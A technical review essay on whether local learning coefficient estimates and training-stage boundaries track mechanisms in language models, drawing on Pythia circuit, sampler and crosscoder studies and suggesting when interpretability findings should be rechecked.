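At a fixed tolerance, a model with a higher LLC should therefore need more bits. This argument is informal, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still stick out of a narrow region. Urdshals and colleagues also prove a formal result about codes that first describe a model and then $n$ data points. The model's description has length about $\lambda\log n$, the same term as in the free energy formula.

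In the experiments, they rounded all weights to evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5 nats. (A rise of 0.5 nats cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 40%.) They did this for checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000, and left out later ones because the original training runs seemed unstable after that. For each model, a straight line relating the smallest number of values to the estimated LLC explained at least 98% of the variation.

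That figure is less impressive than it looks. The fits leave out some checkpoints. Both quantities also rise during training, and the curves look much the same if the training step replaces the LLC, so a lot of other steadily rising quantities might fit as well. A harder test would compare changes between neighbouring checkpoints, or models trained for the same length of time with different settings.

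Other kinds of compression gave mixed results:

- **Factorization** replaces weight matrices with products of smaller ones. Models with higher LLCs mostly resisted it more, but in the 6.9-billion-parameter model the resistance stopped rising late in training while the LLC continued to rise.
- **Random noise** behaved as expected when it was proportional to each weight. Noise of the same size on every weight gave a more complicated picture, probably because the weights themselves changed in size during training.
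- **Pruning**, here the removal of randomly chosen attention heads, gave loss curves too irregular to compare with the LLC.
- **Rounding** itself failed at step 90,000 in the models with 14 and 70 million parameters.

The estimates are also unrealistically small, in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights. With an LLC of 300, a billion weights and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the formula gives 0.0000003 bits per weight, but even a choice between two values takes one bit. Urdshals and colleagues list this among the open problems of LLC estimation. Their result is good evidence that the estimate responds to a model's fragility, but the result doesn't separate degeneracy from ordinary curvature, because small rounding errors raise a quadratic loss in proportion to its total curvature.

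The LLC rose smoothly in all the models above 70 million parameters, with no obvious stage boundaries. But these curves start too late to show much about the induction circuit. Pythia models process about 2.1 million tokens per step, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), so the curves' starting point, step 2,000, comes after about 4.2 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so most of that window would already have passed.

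### A circuit for matching brackets

Testing whether the LLC tracks a mechanism requires a mechanism identified without using the LLC. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) provide one for Pythia-1B in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. The study covers all 154 public checkpoints, from before training to step 143,000.

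The task is to close nested brackets of four types. After "( [ ] {", the next closing bracket has to be "}". The standard algorithm keeps a list called a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the end and removes the last entry when a bracket closes, so the last entry determines the next closing bracket.

Pythia-1B predicts the right closing bracket at 59.5% of the positions where the text continues with one. Most of its mistakes are opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

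To find the circuit, Ji and colleagues ablated each component, then started from a heavily ablated model and restored components until it recovered 80% of its normal preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. Further interventions, together with attention patterns and probes (linear models that try to read a quantity from the residual stream), suggested what each component does. The circuit has 26 components, which carry out five steps of a computation. They call these steps "stages", but they have nothing to do with stages of training:

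1. The MLP and eight heads in the first layer identify the current token.
2. Five MLPs and three heads update the stack.
3. Five heads read off which type of bracket has to close.
4. One MLP turns that type into a closing bracket.
5. The last three MLPs adjust the final prediction.

The best evidence for the circuit comes from removing the directions in the residual stream that supposedly encode the stack. The team identified 24 of these directions on one set of strings, then removed them from the outputs of the eight components in step 2 on new strings. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing 24 random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. The account is still incomplete, because the model retained only 76% of its preference for the correct bracket when the team kept just the directions they could name.

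The circuit's components also changed roles during training. In a version of the task with two bracket types, three heads in the same layer were important at different points. Ablating L7H4 lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 0.28 at step 1,000, but raised it by 0.24 at step 32,000. L7H5 mattered at step 3,000, and L7H2 still mattered at the end. Because the model reorganized this computation, the 26 components identified at the end of training may not be the right circuit for early checkpoints.

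### Four ways to measure a component

The team measured how far the model's predictions move from the checkpoint's when one component's weights change. Like Furman and Lau's relabeling, this makes the checkpoint an exact minimum, so slopes can't bias the estimate.

Suppose you move a component's weights in random directions by a fraction $r$ of their typical size. The average change in the predictions is then approximately

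$$r^2A + r^4B$$

Ji and colleagues compare four quantities with a component's importance:

- The **Fisher trace**, $A$, is (half) the total curvature over all directions. It comes from the Fisher information, the matrix that says how steeply the predictions change in each direction of weight space.
- The **gain Fisher** is the curvature in just one direction, which turns the component's whole output up or down.
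- The **large-temperature count** is roughly half the number of directions with curvature above a small threshold. The LLC estimate turns into this count when the inverse temperature is large, which is where the confusing name comes from.
- The **quartic coefficient**, $B$, shows whether the change grows faster or slower than curvature alone predicts.

For example, a component with one direction of curvature 10 has the same total curvature as a component with ten directions of curvature 1, but the count is about 0.5 for the first and about 5 for the second. Doubling all the curvatures doubles the total but hardly changes the count.

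These results apply only to small changes in the weights. The team defined a region in which predictions stay nearly the same (among other limits, the loss may change by at most 0.1 nats) and discarded draws outside it. Inside the region, curvature explained almost all of the LLC estimate, and the quartic part made up about 0.03% of a typical estimate at the largest inverse temperature they sampled. At these scales, the LLC estimate therefore adds almost no information beyond the Fisher information.

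The count also did not settle on a definite value. A tenfold increase in inverse temperature made it about four times as large, and it grew even faster at the highest values. No clear gap separates the directions that matter from those that don't, so the count depends on where one puts the threshold, and the true LLC of Pythia-1B remains unknown.

### Does any of them follow the circuit?

The team measured a component's causal effect by setting its output to zero and recording how far the predictions moved. They then checked whether changes in each quantity between neighbouring checkpoints matched changes in this effect. They used rank correlations and controlled for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The table gives the median over components:

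| Quantity | Correlation with the component's own effect, all 144 | Same, for the 26 circuit components | Correlation with the median component's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Large-temperature count | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Quartic coefficient | −0.07 | 0.02 | – |

The Fisher trace is the main result, and its correlation with the component's own effect was positive for 97% of the components. But a component's Fisher trace follows the median effect across the model almost as well as it follows the component's own effect (last column), so most of the 0.51 correlation comes from a trend shared across the model. Part of it is specific to each component, since the correlation with a randomly chosen other component's effect is only 0.26.

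A further experiment helps explain the shared trend. The team built hybrid models with some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one, and measured which weights changed a component's Fisher trace. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change. Earlier parts of the network, which determine the component's input, accounted for 35%, and later parts, which use its output, accounted for most of the rest. A measurement restricted to one head can therefore change a lot even if the head itself barely changes. The same caution applies to the refined LLC curves in the small language model.

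The gain Fisher does far better, but it is almost an ablation, since it measures the effect of reducing a component's output slightly instead of setting it to zero. The high correlation shows that small and large versions of the same intervention agree. The gain Fisher is useful as a low-compute substitute for ablation, but this result provides little evidence about singular learning theory.

The count is the closest of the four to what the LLC is supposed to measure. It tracks components outside the circuit fairly well (0.47) but barely tracks those inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that when an established circuit component becomes more important, curvature grows in directions that the count already includes. This explanation is plausible and fits the example above, but it also implies that the count is a poor tool for following a mechanism after it has formed. Ji and colleagues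 still conclude that the count reflects a component's own role.

Measurements of single components can also miss a function that several components share. At step 32,000, ablating all eight heads in the first layer together lowered the preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, while the effects of ablating them one at a time added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, the joint effect was 1.56 and the individual effects added up to 1.33. The sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with the sum of their individual effects (0.71) but not with the effect of ablating them together (0.03). Measurements on pairs of components detected such interactions somewhat better, with correlations of about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for other pairs.

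### Natural text and the choice of units

At the end of training, the team also estimated each component's LLC with more careful sampling and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by ablation. The correlation was 0.64 on the synthetic brackets but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Among attention heads alone, it was slightly negative on natural text.

There are at least two reasons not to read too much into the fall. The natural text contained only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic data. The result also depends on how the team measured the size of a change. When they moved every weight by the same absolute amount, rather than in proportion to its typical size, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.56. The circuit does seem to matter on natural text, since removing the stack directions lowered accuracy there from 83.6% to 58.2%. But the team identified the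 circuit only on synthetic strings, and other components may account for much of the accuracy on other text.

At the settings used, the LLC estimate ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997, so the 0.64 isn't separate evidence for the LLC either.

The choice of units can reverse a trend. The Fisher trace of the MLP in step 4 fell from 1.07 to 0.16 over training when measured against the final size of its weights, but rose from 0.03 to 0.16 when measured against their size at each checkpoint. The true LLC wouldn't change with the units, but nobody can yet measure it in a model like this.

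All of these results come from a preprint that studies one model on natural text and one artificial task. Pythia-1B is also the only model in its family that its developers trained in the bfloat16 number format, which they used after the loss rose suddenly late in an earlier run. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* leaves it out of a comparison of model sizes partly for this reason. It is unknown whether the format affects measurements like these, so they would be worth repeating on another Pythia model.

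### How far does the sampler move the weights?

The objection with the widest consequences concerns SGLD, the sampler used for nearly all published LLC estimates for transformers. An LLC estimate is supposed to describe the region immediately around a checkpoint, but nobody had checked whether SGLD stays in that region in a model of this size.

Ji and colleagues first ran SGLD on every component at every checkpoint, with a very weak pull towards the checkpoint. In a sample of these runs, the weights moved by a median of 4.8 times their typical size. For the whole model at the end of training, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6 nats, about what guessing at random from the vocabulary would give. The LLC estimate depends on the sampled loss minus the checkpoint's loss, so when the sampled loss is always that high, the estimate is mostly an upside-down loss curve. Over all of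 training, the correlation between the model's estimated LLC and its loss was about −0.99.

These settings were unusually loose, so the team repeated the sampling with the standard software's defaults, including $\gamma = 100$ and a much larger $n\beta$ of 636. The weights still moved by about three times their typical size, and none of the 48 chains ended inside the region where predictions are preserved. With the smaller of two step sizes, the estimate was negative in at least 21 of 24 cases, because the sampler fitted the model to the small set of test strings.

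In Pythia-1B, raising $n\beta$ from 636 to 1,700 did not change how far the chain moved, although *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) warns that a chain can cross into a different low-loss region when $n\beta$ is too small. Nearly all of the movement came from the added noise. After $s$ steps of size $\eta$, noise alone moves each weight by about $\sqrt{\eta s}$, which is 0.04 for 160 steps of size 0.00001. Keeping the chain close with a stronger pull requires a $\gamma$ of about 700,000, at which the loss has almost no influence on the draws. The team therefore restricted the chain to the region directly.

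In the first, loose set of runs, the estimate tracked the quartic coefficient (0.50) but not the Fisher trace (−0.07) or the gain Fisher (−0.02). The quartic coefficient rises and falls almost in step across the model's components, so the estimate mainly picked up a shared trend rather than any component's role. The estimate also tracked how well a probe could read the distance to the last unmatched bracket (0.46), which none of the local measurements did. But changes in the estimate and in the probe's performance between neighbouring checkpoints were almost unrelated (0.02), so the match may just reflect two slow trends.

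The objection is stronger about distance from the checkpoint than about components' roles. The team compared SGLD with components' roles only at the loose settings, which other researchers wouldn't use. They also tested plain SGLD, while Urdshals and colleagues used a version that adapts the step size to each weight, as Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend. The adaptive version doesn't seem to stay close to the checkpoint either. With $n\beta = 30$, an estimated LLC of 100 means that the sampled loss averaged 3.3 nats above the checkpoint's, and many of the Pythia estimates are higher.

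### Does the objection apply to small models?

The distances in Pythia-1B don't apply directly to the language model of about 3 million parameters whose training Hoogland and colleagues divided into stages, because how far a chain moves relative to the weights depends on the size of the weights, the step size and the number of steps. The negative estimates may not apply either, since they came from sampling on just 128 strings.

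But the published numbers suggest that the small model's sampler also left the region where predictions are preserved. The estimated LLC rose by about 58 over training. At $n\beta = 21.7$, this means the gap between the sampled loss and the checkpoint's loss grew by about 2.7 nats. Training lowered the loss by about 4.5 nats, so unless the estimate started well below zero, the sampled models at the end of training had lost more than half of that improvement. Ji and colleagues set the limit at 0.1 nats.

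The small model's LLC curve is therefore better understood as measuring how badly large random changes damage the model than as measuring degeneracy near the checkpoint. Such a measure can still be informative. Wang and colleagues used refined LLCs from a similar sampler to predict that one induction head had specialised in code, and ablation supported the prediction. The objection also doesn't call into question the finding that the stage boundaries recurred across training runs, but it does weaken the inference from a plateau in the curve to a claim about the geometry of a particular solution.

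A direct test would take little compute in a model this small. One could re-estimate the curve using only draws that preserve the model's predictions, and check whether the boundaries at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 remain.

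## Are internal concepts rebuilt between stages?

Some internal concepts are rebuilt during training, but nobody has shown that this happens more around stage boundaries than at other times. Small transformers can replace one solution with another, and billion-parameter models keep changing which features they rely on after their accuracy has levelled off. Much of the other change researchers observe is growth or slow drift. No published study seems to compare feature dictionaries or probes from before and after a boundary in an LLC curve.

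### Four kinds of change

A model can differ from an earlier checkpoint in at least four ways:

- Addition: the model gains new structure, and what it already had keeps working.
- Change of role: a component takes on a new job, as head 0:7 of the small language model did when it went from completing common words to handling brackets.
- Replacement: different components, features or algorithms take over a task the model could already do.
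- Drift: the direction that represents a feature rotates, but the feature still responds to the same tokens and has the same effect on predictions.

Only changes of role and replacements count as reorganization, though drift can look just as large. For example, in a transformer without layer normalization, you could rotate every vector in the residual stream in the same way and adjust the weights to match. Every feature would have a new direction, but the model's predictions would stay the same.

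Accuracy can't distinguish a new feature that replaces an old one from a new feature that works alongside it. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" equally often at two checkpoints. Ablating feature A hurts this prediction at the earlier checkpoint, and ablating feature B hurts it at the later one. B has replaced A if ablating A no longer hurts the prediction at the later checkpoint, but is an addition if ablating A hurts it as much as before.

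A stage boundary is a plateau in the LLC curve, so checkpoints just before and just after one should be very similar. The relevant comparison is therefore between one plateau and the next. The strong version of the claim is that a model rebuilds its concepts every time it moves between plateaus, while the weak version is only that reorganization is more likely in a stretch of training that crosses a boundary than in a comparable stretch that doesn't.

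### A general solution, then a specialised one

The clearest replacement in a small transformer comes from a variant of the regression task. Hoogland and colleagues gave every sequence a new hidden list of numbers, so their model had no lists to memorise. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) instead drew each list of eight numbers from a fixed set. They varied the size of the set, $M$, from 1 to 32,768, and also trained a model with unlimited new lists. Each sequence had 16 examples, and the models had two layers and about 2.65 million weights.

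There are two good ways to do this task:

- Ridge regression estimates the hidden list from the earlier examples by least squares, with a small penalty for large values. It works just as well on new lists of the same kind.
- The specialised solution compares the earlier examples with every list in the fixed set. Its estimate is an average of those lists, in which list $t_m$ has a weight proportional to $\exp\big(-\sum_j (y_j - t_m\cdot x_j)^2/2\sigma^2\big)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise.

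In an invented example, each list is a single number and the set contains only 1 and 3. The model has seen one example, with $x = 1$ and $y = 1.2$. At the noise level in the experiment ($\sigma^2 = 0.125$), the specialised solution estimates 1.00 and ridge regression estimates 1.07. If the hidden number is 1, the specialised solution is closer. If the hidden number is instead 2, which isn't in the set, and $y = 2.1$, the specialised solution estimates 2.66 and ridge regression estimates 1.87, so ridge regression is closer.

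The number of lists determined which solution the models reached, and by what route:

| Number of lists, $M$ | Course of training |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Straight to the specialised solution |
| 6–8 | A partial turn towards ridge regression, then the specialised solution |
| 16–128 | Close to ridge regression, then the specialised solution |
| 182–256 | Close to ridge regression, then part of the way to the specialised solution |
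| 362 or more | To ridge regression, where the model stays |

Carroll and colleagues detected the detour by testing the models on new lists. For intermediate $M$, the loss on these lists fell towards the value for ridge regression, then rose again as the models specialised. It began to rise at about step 2,600 with 16 lists and step 14,700 with 128.

The free energy formula gives a reason for this pattern. When the set is small, the specialised solution has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, so a Bayesian learner has no reason to pass through ridge regression. As the set grows, the specialised solution has more to memorise, so its LLC rises. Its advantage in loss also shrinks, because ridge regression comes close to the best possible predictions. Both effects delay the crossing. If the LLCs differ by 20 and the losses by 0.02, for example, the specialised solution overtakes at about 9,100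 examples. If the losses differ by only 0.002, it overtakes at about 117,000. (These numbers are also invented.)

Carroll and colleagues checked both trends in fully trained models. The gap in loss shrank as $M$ grew, as expected. The LLC of the specialised models rose with $M$ and passed that of the ridge models at about the set size where the detour begins. But it stopped rising once $M$ exceeded 32 lists, which the explanation doesn't predict, and the sampling chains for the smallest sets hadn't fully settled.

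The theory also implies that models should always stop using ridge regression eventually, but those with 362 or more lists never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest several possible reasons without settling on one, including too little capacity or training, a loss of flexibility late in training, and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning. The free energy account therefore explains the order of the two solutions better than it explains when or whether the switch happens.

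These models also show that a replacement can occur without a clear change in the LLC curve. For some of the smaller intermediate sets, the estimated LLC rose sharply at about the time the model began to specialise. For larger sets, the rise was weaker or absent, although the behaviour changed in the same way. In those runs, the switch happened close to a general decline in the LLC that affected every model, which may have hidden the switch's effect on the curve.

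All this evidence of replacement is behavioural. The two solutions differ most on the first few examples and make nearly the same predictions once the model has seen many. A model could therefore appear to replace ridge regression while keeping the machinery for it and adding memorised lists that correct its early predictions. Ablating the components that carry out ridge regression, before and after the switch, would show whether the model replaced them or added to them.

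### Features that change after accuracy levels off

In larger models, researchers can look for reorganization in the features themselves. Separate dictionaries for each checkpoint are hard to compare because nothing links a feature in one to a feature in another. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints together. If $a_c(x)$ is the activation of checkpoint $c$ on token $x$, the crosscoder computes

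$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c E_c\,a_c(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a_c(x) = D_c\,f(x) + b_c$$

Here $f(x)$ lists how active each feature is, and training pushes most of its entries to zero. The function $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero, the matrices $E_c$ and $D_c$ belong to checkpoint $c$, and $\hat a_c(x)$ is the crosscoder's reconstruction of that checkpoint's activation. Each feature has one activation per token but a separate direction in $D_c$ for every checkpoint. A feature is absent at a checkpoint if its direction there has almost no length, and it is drifting if its direction rotates between checkpoints while its length stays stable.

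The crosscoder gives each feature one activation per token, shared across checkpoints, so it treats the feature as responding to the same tokens throughout training. If a feature gradually came to respond to different tokens, the crosscoder would probably show one feature fading and another appearing, and the change could be mistaken for a replacement.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of three models of about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They compared pairs and triplets of checkpoints, choosing points where the model's activations or its accuracy on subject–verb agreement had changed noticeably. For Pythia, these came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens.

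For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb. They then compared these effects across checkpoints with a measure they call the relative indirect effect. If $e_c$ is the effect at checkpoint $c$, the feature's share there is

$$\frac{|e_c|}{\sum_{c'} |e_{c'}|}$$

Effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 at three checkpoints, for example, give shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Some of the features in Pythia were:

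| What the feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", as a word or part of one | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia relied more on features for particular tokens early in training and more on features for grammatical categories later. Its accuracy rose from near chance to over 90% by 4 billion training tokens and then stayed about the same. Most of the important features at 4 billion tokens still mattered at 286 billion, but many mattered at only one of the two checkpoints. This is partial replacement by the definition above, since the model does the task about as well with a different mix of features.

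BLOOM changed in a similar way. Early in training, it used separate features for the same grammatical function in different languages, and later it used more shared ones. Between 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, the overlap between languages in the ten most important features rose considerably, although accuracy had already levelled off. Languages in Latin script ended up sharing the most features, while Hindi and Arabic kept more separate ones.

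The results don't show when the replacement happened. The interval from 4 billion to 286 billion tokens covers almost all of Pythia's training, so the features could have changed in one burst or a few at a time. The measure also doesn't distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones. A feature that supports the correct verb by 0.2 at one checkpoint and opposes it by 0.2 at another gets an equal share at each, although its role has reversed. Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by hand, which they acknowledge is partly subjective, and approximated the effects with gradients instead of ablating every feature.

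### Most features persist once they form

Internal concepts appear to change more continuously when many more checkpoints are compared. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features existed in the randomly initialised network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2.1 billion tokens, and some formed abruptly while others grew slowly.

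In the smaller model, most of these newer features were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from step 1,000 or later. But a feature's presence doesn't show that it is important, because it can remain in the dictionary after the model has stopped relying on it for a task.

Ge and colleagues found that around step 1,000, the direction of a typical feature turned until it was almost perpendicular to its earlier direction. Training was probably mostly adding new features at this point, not rebuilding old ones, because the features they measured were weak or absent before then. A feature that barely exists has a nearly arbitrary direction, and two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. After the turn, the features rotated slowly, and their final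 directions still resembled the ones they had soon after step 1,000, which is consistent with drift.

Ge and colleagues also found that features replaced one another within a single task. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model must match the verb to "teachers" rather than "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features for phrases such as "near the desk" and for the ends of those phrases. Three of the later features were each the largest contributor at different points in training. At every checkpoint, a few dozen features were enough to disrupt or restore the model's performance on the tested tasks.

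Some of the change around step 1,000 is also in how the model expresses information it already encodes. The readout (or unembedding) is the matrix that turns the final state of the residual stream into a score for each possible next token. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that the readout of Pythia models changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B's own readout scored "is" higher than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When the researchers applied the readout from the end of training to the same internal state, "are" scored higher.

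They also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. With a faster readout, the models' outputs caught up sooner with what a probe could find in their internal states, and the final loss hardly changed. They trained each model only once. Still, a sudden improvement in a model's answers may come from a change in the readout rather than from the model forming or rebuilding a concept.

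Probes mostly show concepts appearing and then remaining readable. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), the accuracy of probes for sentiment and simple moral distinctions rose from chance to a plateau within 1,000 steps. Probes for distinctions that depend on combining several words improved more gradually. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used sparse dictionaries in *The Birth of Knowledge* and also found clear thresholds in training at which features for particular subjects emerge.

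A probe refit at every checkpoint can stay equally accurate while the feature drifts or another feature replaces it, so a flat accuracy curve doesn't rule out later reorganization. Applying an old probe to later checkpoints would reveal a change of direction, but ablation would then be needed to tell drift from replacement.

These changes are hard to relate to stage boundaries. The Pythia LLC curves from the last section start after the turning point at step 1,000 and rise smoothly in all but the smallest models. If those curves are right, the later turnover of features happened without any obvious boundary.

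### Heads change while the algorithm stays

The best evidence for continuity comes from circuits. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They studied one task in the most detail. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". By the end of training, the models do this in three steps:

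1. Induction heads, and in some models heads that detect repeated tokens, register that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Other heads use this information to steer attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

The heads that carried out these steps changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. On another task, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost that behaviour late in training, just as another head developed it. The model's performance didn't fall in either case.

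Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm had changed too. At each checkpoint, they identified the heads of each type again and used path patching to measure how much of the total effect at each step of the algorithm came from heads of the expected type. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They did not shift much when individual heads dropped out or joined.

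In these cases, training replaces components but leaves the algorithm the same. The bracket circuit in Pythia-1B fits this pattern, since three heads in the same layer mattered at different times. The feature studies found something similar at a finer scale, where many features persisted while others replaced one another. Whether a model has "rebuilt" a concept therefore depends on the level of description, because a map of individual heads can go out of date while the description of the steps they carry out stays correct.

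The method limits the evidence for a stable algorithm. Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm at the end of training, then looked for it only at checkpoints where every type of head was already present, so they could not have found an earlier algorithm that this one displaced. A share of 50% also leaves room for other mechanisms. All four tasks are easy, and Tigges and colleagues think harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, may show different trends. Even among these tasks, the components of the gendered-pronoun circuit changed substantially late in training.

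He and colleagues raise a different concern: some tests of a head's function pass through the readout, so a score can change because the readout changed, even if the head did not. This probably doesn't explain the name-mover head that stopped at 30 billion tokens, because that was around step 14,000, long after the readout changed most.

### Does every boundary rebuild concepts?

The strong form of the claim is almost certainly false, because a network can produce a stage boundary just by adding new structure. In the earlier linear network with two pairs of weights, the loss levels off after the product of the first pair reaches its target and before the product of the second pair grows. The first product then stays at its target while the second grows, so the network adds something new on each side of the plateau without rebuilding what it had already learned.

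The small language model may have done much the same at step 900, when it shifted from learning bigrams to learning longer sequences. Nobody has shown that it rebuilt its earlier knowledge in the process.

The weak form has some support. In the small language model, several heads had different main roles at the step-8,500 boundary than at the end of training. In one list-sorting model, the heads switched from dividing the numbers between them to copy-suppression at a turning point in the measurements, where Urdshals and Urdshals placed a stage boundary. The LLC also rose sharply in some of Carroll and colleagues' models when those models began to specialise.

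But another head in a list-sorting model took up copy-suppression without any visible change in the LLC, and Carroll and colleagues' models with larger sets specialised without a clear rise in it. More importantly, none of these studies measured how much reorganization occurs in comparable stretches of training without a boundary. Components may change role so often that any long stretch would contain some examples.

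### How to test the weak claim

The small language model is a good place to start, because it is cheap to retrain and its boundaries are known. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Estimate the LLC curve with several sampler settings and keep only the boundaries that appear with all of them. Do this before looking at any features.
2. Choose a pair of checkpoints around each boundary, with the later step 1.3 times the earlier one. For the boundary at step 6,500, these would be about steps 5,700 and 7,400. A fixed ratio is better than a fixed number of steps because training slows down.
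3. Choose control pairs with the same ratio that lie entirely inside a stage, such as steps 2,000 and 2,600, 11,000 and 14,300, or 25,000 and 32,500.
4. Train one crosscoder on all these checkpoints together, and repeat it with several random seeds to see how much the features vary by chance.
5. Fix a set of predictions that the model already makes well at the earlier checkpoint of each pair. Ablate every head and every important feature at both checkpoints, and record how much each ablation hurts those predictions.

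The score for a pair should count only what the model stops relying on. Let $e_i$ be the harm from ablating component $i$ at the earlier checkpoint and $e_i'$ the harm at the later one, with negative values set to zero. The lost share is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i \max(0,\ e_i - e_i')}{\sum_i e_i}$$

Suppose two features have effects of 0.8 and 0.2. If these change to 0.3 and 0.7, $R = 0.5$, which indicates replacement. If they change to 0.8 and 0.7, $R = 0$, because the model has only added to what it had. Drift also gives a score of about zero, provided the researchers ablate each feature along its current direction. They should leave out predictions the model has become worse at, since forgetting a task would also raise the score. Ablating groups of components as well as single ones would catch cases where several share a function.

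If the weak claim is true, the pairs that cross a boundary should have higher scores than the controls. One run has only four boundaries, so a difference could easily arise by chance. One could check this by shifting the whole set of boundaries along the logarithmic time axis many times and recomputing the scores. He et al. used a similar method to test whether several kinds of change in the readout coincided more often than chance would predict. Runs with different seeds would help, but their boundaries fall at similar steps. Models trained on different data would be more informative if their boundaries came at different times.

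Development pauses at a stage boundary, so two checkpoints close to either side of it might show less change than the controls, even if the two stages reorganized different parts of the model. The experiment should therefore also compare the middle of one stage with the middle of the next, using controls with the same ratio of steps. It could also split each stage in half. If the same components changed in both halves of a stage, but different ones changed in neighbouring stages, that would be good evidence that the boundaries separate distinct developments.

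Training the crosscoders should take little compute. Bayazit and colleagues estimate about 12 hours on one GPU to train a crosscoder on three checkpoints of a billion-parameter model, and this model is hundreds of times smaller. If the control pairs scored as high as the pairs around LLC boundaries, a boundary would be no better than any other point in training as a sign of reorganization. If the pairs around boundaries gained more features than the control pairs but lost no more of their old ones, the boundaries would mark growth rather than reorganization.

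## When should earlier findings be rechecked?

A researcher should recheck a finding before relying on it at a later checkpoint, which usually takes less compute than computing an LLC curve. Stage boundaries are therefore most useful for suggesting when to look for undiscovered structure. How long a finding lasts depends on what kind it is. Probe directions have mostly transferred from base models to their successors. Sparse dictionaries have transferred less reliably, and the label for a single head can become wrong within one training run.

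A finding about a model at one training step remains true of that step, but it may not hold later. The label "n-gram head" was right for head 0:7 of the small language model at step 8,500, but it would be a mistake to assume that it still applies at step 50,000 or after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses.

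### Head labels and circuits

A head's label becomes false when the head takes on different work or another head takes over its work. Wang and colleagues saw both in the small language model. The quickest useful retest is to ablate the head at the later checkpoint on a fixed list of predictions it helped with when it was labelled. This test can miss new roles, so it also helps to check which token predictions in fresh text the ablation damages most.

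An account of a circuit can become partly outdated as training continues. Results from the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues followed suggest that a list of the circuit's attention heads is likely to become inaccurate sooner than a description of the steps it carries out.

The evidence on post-training is mixed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) summarises two studies. Prakash and colleagues (2024) examined how a model tracks which entity has which attribute, and found that the same components do this more strongly after fine-tuning. But Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that how a model computes refusals depends on the post-training method, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism. Findings about circuits that safety training targets may therefore be among the riskiest to carry over to a post-trained model.

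Researchers can retest a circuit by ablating everything outside it and comparing the remaining performance with the original figure. If performance is still high, they should also test the model with only the circuit ablated, because a second mechanism may have formed alongside it.

When a retest fails, "model stitching", which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, can help locate the change. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) applied it to models that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. In two models, the answers had changed during supervised fine-tuning, and the weights responsible were in the early layers. Someone who rechecked only the layers closest to the answer would have missed the cause.

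### Probe directions

A probe can fail because the model's direction for the property has rotated, because the model no longer represents the property, or because the probe's direction now also tracks something else. A moderate rotation can do little damage. Suppose two classes of prompt are 4 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction. If the line between their means rotates by 30°, 87% of that separation remains along the probe's direction. The AUC, which is the probability that the probe ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, falls only from 0.998 to 0.993.

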